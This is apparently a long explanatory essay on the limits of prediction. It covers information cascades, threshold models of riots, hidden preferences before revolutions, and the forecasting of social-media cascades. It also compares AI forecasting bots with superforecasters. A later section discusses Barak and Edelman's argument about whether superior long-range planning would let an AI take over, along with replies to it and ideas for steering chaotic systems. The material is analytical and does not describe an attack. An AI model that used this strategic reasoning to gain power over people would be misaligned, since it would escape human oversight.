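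A smaller experiment could test how much detail a brain scan needs. Researchers would record volunteers' brain activity just before a series of simple choices, then try to predict the choices from increasingly detailed versions of the recordings. If the activity of large groups of neurons were enough for nearly perfect predictions, finer detail would not matter for those choices. If every increase in detail improved the predictions, Aaronson's possibility would be more plausible.

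## Why hits, cascades and uprisings are hard to foresee

Knowing what each person would choose alone isn't enough to predict what a crowd will choose, because people copy one another. Nobody can tell whether a hit song was bound to succeed, either, because history runs only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same music market, Music Lab, several times at once.

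They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. A fifth of the participants chose without seeing what anyone else had done. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", each with download counts that started at zero, where participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

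A song's share of the downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality. Luck appeared as differences between the worlds, which had the same songs and similar listeners. The unpredictability of song i was

$$u_i = \text{the average of } |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}| \text{ over all pairs of worlds } j, k$$

where m is the song's market share in a given world. Two groups of independent listeners would also differ slightly by chance. To measure this, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as each world, with about 1,400 people instead of 700, and split it at random 1,000 times.

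Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the worlds differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The comparison is imperfect because 36% of the first version's participants were female, compared with 74% of the second's. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Each song had only about 17 downloads per world in the first version, far fewer than in a real market, but Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

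They conclude that there are inherent limits on how well success can be predicted, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That goes further than their evidence. The worlds were alike only on average, and each had a different 700 people arriving in a different order. A forecaster who knew who would arrive when, and how each person would react to the counts, might have predicted each world's hits. The experiment does show that nobody could have predicted the hits precisely from the songs and the audience's general taste, which is roughly what a record company knows.

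A standard example from probability theory shows how copying can have this effect. An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls gradually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red, the final share has about a two-in-three chance of being within five percentage points of 60%. Watching the urn fill to 100 balls therefore helps predict the final share far more than studying the urn beforehand.

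### Sensible people who copy a mistake

Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because others ahead of them in the queue had done so. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how rational people can behave like this. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and three decades of later work.

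Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. People choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not earlier hints. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint.

Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob follows his too, because if it disagrees with Ann's the evidence is balanced. If they choose the same restaurant, Carol knows of two hints in its favour and has at most one against, so she copies them whatever her own hint is. Dan learns nothing new from her choice, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their hints cancel out and Carol follows her own, as Ann did.

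Each pair is right together with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong together with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise the next pair decides. The share of cascades that settle on the worse restaurant is therefore

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 15.5\%$$

If undecided people toss a coin instead, the share rises to about 24.7%, because Bob may then agree with Ann by accident.

A hundred people with such hints could identify the better restaurant almost with certainty if they pooled them, but the cascade wastes nearly all of that information. A forecaster who knew which restaurant was better, and predicted that the crowd would choose it, would still be wrong 15.5% of the time. Knowing everyone's hints would help little without knowing who would choose first. But someone who saw Ann and Bob make the same choice could predict every later choice.

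That prediction holds only until news arrives. A thousand people may have chosen the restaurant, but their choices reflect only two hints. One bad review as reliable as a single hint cancels one of those, and the next person whose own hint is unfavourable will go elsewhere. The model also depends on people having few options. If they can show how confident they are, for instance by how much they invest, others can often work out their hints and keep learning.

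### A riot that depends on one person

People also copy one another because it is safer to act in a group than alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

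If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with a single rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and this one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

Predicting the riot takes hardly any computing. If F(r) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below r, the share rioting at each step is

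$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r). The difficulty is in measuring the thresholds. In a chaotic system every small error grows exponentially, whereas here many errors are harmless and others are decisive. Lowering the threshold of 50 to 49 changes nothing, but raising it to 51 stops the riot at 50 people.

Knowing how thresholds are distributed in a population isn't enough to predict whether a particular crowd will riot. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly in the same way, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds exactly matched the city's distribution.

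Real people don't follow such exact rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of rioting at each step:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.2(T - L)}}$$

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already rioting. Someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter then joins with a probability of 45%, so a small gap rarely stops a riot for long. They tested crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve close to a tipping point. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed, depending on who happened to be in the crowd. With the looser rule, all of them spread within 25 steps. A little randomness in individuals had made the crowd more predictable, though crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

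Randomness can also make a quiet crowd less predictable. If 100 people all have a threshold of 25 and follow it exactly, no one riots. Under the looser rule, each person has a 0.67% chance of rioting unprompted at each step, so the chance that at least one does so in a given step is 49%. Macy and Evtushenko found that these accidental instigators sometimes set off riots in crowds that would otherwise have stayed calm. But their simulated crowds never go home or face police, so a small gap may matter more in a real crowd.

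### Revolutions and hidden preferences

Under a repressive government, many people hide what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that this is why some major revolutions take everyone by surprise. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for their public position against the discomfort of lying about their private one. They join the opposition once it seems large enough.

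In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first. If people come to expect that fewer than 20% will oppose it, anyone wavering stays silent. If they expect more than 20%, each defection encourages the next until everyone has changed sides. Before the defections start, the country looks as calm as one whose government is popular.

Even people with excellent information have missed revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until the last few weeks. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to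 see the revolution, and the tsar fell soon afterwards.

Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that came as a surprise, so his cases don't prove that revolutions are unpredictable. They don't show how often observers foresaw other revolutions, or how often hated governments survived. But his theory explains which data the observers lacked. The decisive facts were people's private opinions, and even the citizens who held them didn't know how many others agreed. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* applies the same reasoning to the Arab uprisings that followed when Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian vegetable seller, set himself on fire.

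### Forecasting before and after the start

Social media record much more about crowds than earlier observers could see, so they offer a better test of how far data can help prediction. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link, using only information available before the first retweet. On 852 million tweets from February 2015, their best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. A model using only information about the content had an R² below 0.05, even when that included the link's past success. Using only the past success of the person tweeting worked almost as well as using all the information.

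Martin and colleagues then used a simulated network of 7 million users to estimate the best score any forecaster could achieve. Each item had an infectiousness, the average number of new people each sharer passed it to. They ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for each combination of starting user and infectiousness. When every item was equally infectious and the forecaster knew the starting user and the infectiousness exactly, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between items, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each item's exact infectiousness. This is probably because the most infectious items produce large cascades whose sizes vary greatly. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered the maximum further.

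This ceiling also depends on what the forecaster knows. The simulation randomly determines whether each follower shares an item, but a real forecaster might learn which followers were online and in the mood to share.

Today's large AI models can judge a post's words and pictures far better than the software of 2016 could. That may not help much, because even a link's own record, which is fairly direct evidence of its appeal, added little to predictions. Simulating the audience person by person might help more, but the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested in 2025 captured little of what distinguishes one person from another. A simulated crowd with the same weakness could miss the unusual people who start riots, though nobody tested those twins on sharing or protest.

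Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues used the first five reshares of 150,572 Facebook photos to predict whether each photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, while their model was right 79.5% of the time. With timing information alone, its accuracy was 78%, and with content alone it was 56%. Predicting whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 was easier. When different people posted the same photo, the cascades varied greatly in size, but the model often predicted the largest from how the cascades began.

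Martin and colleagues point out that such forecasts amount to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today. They give no guidance on how to create a hit, and they don't extend very far ahead. In the Facebook data, about half the cascades that reach any given size go on to double. Growing from 5 reshares to 1,280 takes eight doublings, so only about one in 256 photos with five reshares gets there, and picking out that photo is much harder than predicting the next doubling.

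### Watching, measuring and seeding

A superintelligence that monitored millions of conversations could notice many cascades within their first few steps. But most cascades that start small die out, and the important ones may look much like the rest at that stage. The demonstrations that led to Iran's revolution had already begun when the CIA judged the Shah secure.

Measuring thresholds could give earlier warning, since private messages and searches contain evidence of what people hide in public. But people may not know at what point they would join a protest, and that point also depends on who else is there. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people out of 100 rioting and stays out. If 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

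Rough measurements are sometimes enough. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 8, almost nobody riots. If the standard deviation is 20, almost everybody does. An error of two or three in the standard deviation makes little difference in either case, but at about 12.2 a tiny change raises the number of rioters from around six to nearly 100. A predictor could therefore learn that a crowd or country was close to tipping without knowing whether or when it would. Kuran proposed scoring this as the size of the possible shift in public support minus the push needed to start it. In his example with a 20% tipping point, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

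The predictor might also have to keep its measurements secret, because publishing them could change people's behaviour, as publishing a forecast can. Published proof that more than 20% of citizens privately opposed the government could start the revolution.

Causing an outcome can require less knowledge than predicting it. One paid agitator would restart Granovetter's stalled riot, which needs only a second rioter. Someone could fill the worse restaurant by bribing Ann and Bob, provided nobody found out. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a test of this with 12,207 participants in an online music market. The researchers reversed the songs' true popularity in some of the displayed figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

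*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that opposition to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not. Good data on a country's wealth or grievances may therefore not settle whether the vanguard can succeed.

Even a successful push may not last, because rivals can push back. Kuran suggests this is one reason revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, since their leaders remember how quickly support for the last government collapsed.

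## Whether AI forecasters can go far beyond the best people

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters in public tournaments that cover elections, wars and recessions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans worked in teams and used simple automated tools. They argued that in many fields the irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit it sets.

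Scott Alexander quotes this prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He admits he has found no decisive refutation but still thinks it is probably wrong. In another post there, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, he gives a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

According to Alexander's figures, the professionals on the forecasting website Metaculus have a Brier score of about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster who was always 86% confident, and right 86% of the time, would also score 0.12. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nearly all of that 0.12 is unavoidable. If a third of it were avoidable, an ideal forecaster would score 0.08, the same as someone who was always 91% confident and right 91% of the time.

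Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather. His study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use measures such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. The sports markets scored only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while the professionals on Metaculus scored 0.13 better.

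### Results against professionals

Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that use AI models to research and answer questions without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the bots that had done best on the other questions and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts.

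The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Approximate shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
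| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from chance. Still, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

Two seasons are too few to establish that the bots are levelling off at the human limit, though a gain of 19 points followed by a gain of one could mean that. The change between spring and summer is well within chance, and the bots had also shown no clear improvement over the first four tournaments before they nearly closed the gap.

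The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions, half generated by computer from regularly updated data such as share prices, and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

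The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The objection is sound, though Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

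ForecastBench tries to make the scores comparable by adjusting for difficulty. For a market question, the adjusted score is

$$(f - y)^2 - (m - y)^2$$

where f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day the forecast was due, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. By the calculations of Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, the superforecasters average −0.0173 and Cassi's system −0.0220. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The comparison also assumes that beating the market is as hard now as it was in 2024. If prediction markets have become more accurate since then, it understates what the AI systems have achieved.

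The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Market prices and trading profits

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can score well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

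Copying doesn't explain Cassi's result, because a system that submitted the market's latest price would have an adjusted score of zero. But the evidence that Cassi beat the market is weaker, because a few of the 527 entries will seem to beat it by luck, and no entry's lead remains significant after a correction for this. Dominus argues that Cassi deserves a separate test because others had already singled it out. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on this benchmark, so the test is not independent. The superforecasters are a fairer case because they were the chosen comparison from the start, but they also saw market prices.

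People can still sometimes beat a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. Much of the difference comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

Founders of AI forecasting companies say their systems beat markets by far more. One told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. A second said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but he presents no audited accounts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

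Even if the claims are true, they don't show that AI has better judgment than the best people, because a bot can check hundreds of small markets a week and correct obvious mispricing that nobody else has had time to find. The first founder said he could not repeat his gain because his system had already taken the easy money and rivals were competing for the rest. Profitable forecasts usually become less profitable for the same reasons.

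### Why equal scores don't reveal a ceiling

Two forecasters can have the same score and make different mistakes. If f and m are their forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast is

$$\left(\frac{f+m}{2} - y\right)^2 = \frac{(f-y)^2 + (m-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(f-m)^2}{4}$$

When two equally accurate forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either. If they typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.01. So if two equally accurate forecasters have the same evidence and disagree, neither has reached the limit of accuracy that the evidence allows.

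In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the price did not reflect all the available information. They also found that language models hedge too much, for example by answering 60% when the true probability is 85%. A simple statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% reduces this error.

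Today's bots have other faults that developers could fix. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots can't read some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are overconfident. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind partly because a bot can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

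None of this shows how much better a forecaster could become, but Alexander made three rough estimates by analogy. In the lowest, AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, and in the highest, by about as much as chess programs have improved on human champions. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, the AI would on average give it 54% in the lowest case and 62% in the highest. Alexander calls some of the arithmetic behind these figures "napkin math", and forecasting may not resemble chess. Still, the estimates give "far beyond the best people" a more definite meaning, and even the highest is far from certainty.

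### Longer lead times and "what if" questions

The Metaculus questions in spring 2026 were all about events within about five months, so the bots' success is little evidence of how well they would forecast years ahead. Tetlock found in his early research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In a 2023 paper on long-range forecasts, he and his colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. How quickly accuracy falls therefore depends on the subject.

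EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, with lead times from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. But a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can also achieve this match, so it doesn't show that anyone could tell which distant events were more likely to happen.

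AI systems readily answer long-range questions. Alexander asked two of them for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The forecasts may agree only because the AI systems and the superforecaster reason alike, and nobody can score the forecasts for years.

Decision-makers also need to know what would happen if they acted differently. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Systems from about a year ago did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

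Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of a recession is 60% whoever wins. If it is strong, the opposition has a 20% chance of winning, and the chance of a recession is 10% whoever wins. Overall, the chance of a recession is then 50% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even though the election result doesn't affect the economy.

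A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. But ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to forecast one by one, though an AI could do it with fairly little computing. The forecaster must also have thought of the factors that matter. Real elections can't be rerun to check the answer, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success there would show that a system can separate causes from coincidences in a game, where the rules are much simpler than those of politics.

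### Forecasting AI's own progress

Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. That November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

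One miss like this proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that they were avoidable, although misses about one fast-moving technology are not independent. Some experts also dispute that forecasting AI poses a special problem.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability were also too cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, several systems had roughly matched that score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver had earlier predicted AI would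 take 10 to 15 years to match the best forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

Popper's argument about future knowledge doesn't excuse the 5% forecast, which concerned only whether a proof would come. The case is evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit on every subject, but it doesn't show that AI forecasters are better, since they were wrong too.

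### Results that would favour each side

Narayanan and Kapoor would be right if AI models kept improving at mathematics and programming but still only matched good human teams on new geopolitical questions, and wrong if each new generation of models beat the last on new questions and the lead over people kept growing. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

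The smaller the lead, the more questions a test needs to confirm it. In spring 2026, with 99 questions, the margin of error on the Metaculus score was about 3.6 points either way. If questions continue to vary as much, confirming a lead of two points would take more than 300 questions, and a lead of one point about 1,300. Alexander's lowest estimate, 54% instead of 50%, is worth almost eight points on an evenly balanced question, though less on questions that are nearly settled. A gain of that size should become visible within a few seasons. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would count as meaningful, so both sides could claim to be right if AI kept a lasting lead of one point.

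Human scores are also a changing benchmark, because top forecasters now use AI in their research. The gap between AI and human forecasters could stay at zero while both improved. Metaculus could check for this by asking some professionals to work without AI. It also runs its own bots, which give different AI models nearly identical instructions, so it can compare new models with old ones on the same questions.

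The subject of the questions matters too. In spring the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions but trailed by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions. These samples are small, but if the pattern lasted, AI could pull far ahead of people on sales figures and share prices but stay level with them on elections and wars. That would bear out Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics.

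## Whether strategic advantage needs long-range prediction

An AI that forecasts much better than people might still gain little strategic advantage from doing so. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence would help AI far more with short-term work than with long-term plans. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. Raising a country's output over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy until millions of people have lived under it for years.

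They reason that very near events are easy to predict and very distant ones are impossible to predict, so extra intelligence helps mainly in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Beyond that zone, a simple rule of thumb predicts as well as the most sophisticated model.

Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary firms. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from AI systems that can explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as revenue. In the other, an AI makes every decision and follows a strategy that nobody else can understand, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons spread across an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that the second firm would do much better, because chance events would keep upsetting its elaborate plans. An AI trying to take control might therefore have no great advantage over people equipped with powerful short-term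 AI.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

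The same figures also offer some evidence that intelligence helps, because heads of larger firms scored higher. Those running firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those running firms with 25 to 249 scored 0.6. AI Impacts adds that if a job demands charisma as well as intelligence, the people who get it will be less intelligent than those chosen for intelligence alone. That could be true even if more intelligence always improved their decisions.

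### Replies to Barak and Edelman

AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but says that long-range planning doesn't require less skill, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is hard. The benefit of being a little cleverer does decline, however. On this view, AI's advantage in strategy may be smaller than people expect, but not close to zero.

The history of chess gives some reason to doubt that having a human in charge would help the firm. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once programs became so strong that the person added nothing. Business is far less predictable than chess, as Barak and Edelman would answer, but unpredictability alone doesn't explain why a human executive would add anything.

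A reader of their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, whereas they would have to show that none does. Another reader questioned the distinction between short-term and long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof. If AI is good at such research, it is already good at some long-term planning.

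The most important reply is that chaos erases information about some quantities but leaves others predictable. Weather stays within fixed bounds, so a long forecast eventually becomes no better than the seasonal average. Wealth and technology are not near any upper limit, and they have grown for centuries without settling around an average. A strategist cares about its share of that growth, and an advantage there can compound. Intelligence could therefore matter even if anyone can extend the overall trend, which a defender of Barak and Edelman could cite as a reason that intelligence adds little.

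Suppose two rivals start with equal resources. One grows by 12% a year on average and the other by 10%, and luck independently moves each rival's growth by about five percentage points from year to year. The faster one has a 61% chance of being ahead after one year, 90% after 20 years and 96% after 40. Over the same 40 years, the typical error in a forecast of its size rises from less than 5% to roughly 30%. The winner therefore becomes easier to predict over time, even though its size becomes harder to predict. The example assumes that the faster rival keeps its advantage for decades, but real competitors would try to prevent that by copying it.

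### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent that can keep intervening may not need to predict far ahead. Heninger calculated that a pinball's path becomes unpredictable after about a dozen bounces, but in *You can't predict a game of pinball* he also describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Most of their points therefore come from the parts of the table where the ball's path is predictable.

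*Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to get a high score, or appear to, without predicting the ball's path, such as moving the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine, paying an expert to play, or finding an obscure machine on which nobody has tried to set a record. Someone who doesn't care about the rules has many more options than a physicist's model of the game includes.

Small corrections can also make a chaotic system behave regularly. Such a system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable. Left alone, it passes close to one of these paths and then wanders off. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a way to keep the system on a desired path, by waiting until it comes near and then applying a small push at each step.

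Lorenz's doubling rule, which replaces any number x above ½ with 2 − 2x, shows how this works. A number that is exactly ⅔ stays there forever, but any deviation doubles at each step. Now let a controller add a small push p:

$$x_{n+1} = 2 - 2x_n + p_n, \qquad p_n = 2\left(x_n - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Substituting the push into the rule gives exactly ⅔. If the largest allowed push is 0.01, the controller must wait until the number is within 0.005 of ⅔, which takes about 200 steps on average. Halving the largest push doubles the wait. Once the number is within range, a controller with instruments accurate to 0.001 can hold it within 0.002 of ⅔ for as long as the pushes continue. The same instruments would support a forecast of only about nine steps.

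The method doesn't require the system's equations, because an experimenter can estimate everything it needs from past measurements. Physicists soon used it in the laboratory to switch a chaotic system between different repeating motions. Ott and colleagues considered chaos an advantage, since small pushes to a system that already repeats itself can change its behaviour only slightly.

Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used the same sensitivity to shorten the wait. Under the doubling rule, a push of 0.001 grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, so a controller can send the number almost anywhere by choosing a push of 0.001 or less. They reported that their procedure for directing a system to a target worked even with some noise.

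These techniques have had less practical effect than the theory might suggest. They can only stabilise motions that a system already has. Van Nostrand and Altair's *quick look applications of chaos theory* checked commonly cited uses of chaos theory in general and found that most never came into wide use.

### Von Neumann's weather

Von Neumann, the co-founder of game theory, had much larger ambitions for control. At the end of 1945 he called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton, where they agreed that people might be able to change the weather deliberately. *Climate Modification Schemes*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, says they thought this could matter greatly in the next war, for instance if a drought were used to ruin Soviet harvests. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) says von Neumann listed weather modification as a possible result when he applied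 for funding for the first computer forecasts.

The physicist Freeman Dyson summarised a talk that von Neumann gave around 1950: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains that the wording is Dyson's recollection. People can now seed some clouds but still can't steer storms.

The doubling rule suggests one reason. A push and a measurement error grow at the same rate, so a push that starts smaller than the error stays smaller. If a controller nudged the atmosphere by less than its measurement error, it would certainly change next week's weather but couldn't predict how. An arbitrarily small push can steer a chaotic system only if the controller's measurement error is even smaller. Otherwise, the controller must push harder, or observe the result and push again.

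### Adjusting instead of predicting

Sometimes an agent can't influence events but can adapt to them. The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, modelled a planner who tries to keep a decision X, such as a tax rate, close to a target that changes over time. The planner receives new forecasts in every period and pays a cost proportional to the square of any change in X. If that cost is fairly high by the standards of their model, and each period counts for 5% less than the one before, the best choice is approximately

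$$X_{\text{new}} = 0.58\,X_{\text{old}} + 0.19\,\hat\theta_0 + 0.11\,\hat\theta_1 + 0.06\,\hat\theta_2 + 0.03\,\hat\theta_3 + \dots$$

where θ̂₀ is the forecast of the present target, θ̂₁ the forecast for one period ahead, and so on. (These weights use a cost parameter of 3.) The forecast for ten periods ahead has a weight of only about 0.0005, because the planner will have plenty of chances to adjust before then. Millner and Heyen conclude that accurate short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than accurate long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive.

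Farmers are a contrasting case in *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association. They choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the rain fails, so they need a forecast for the whole season.

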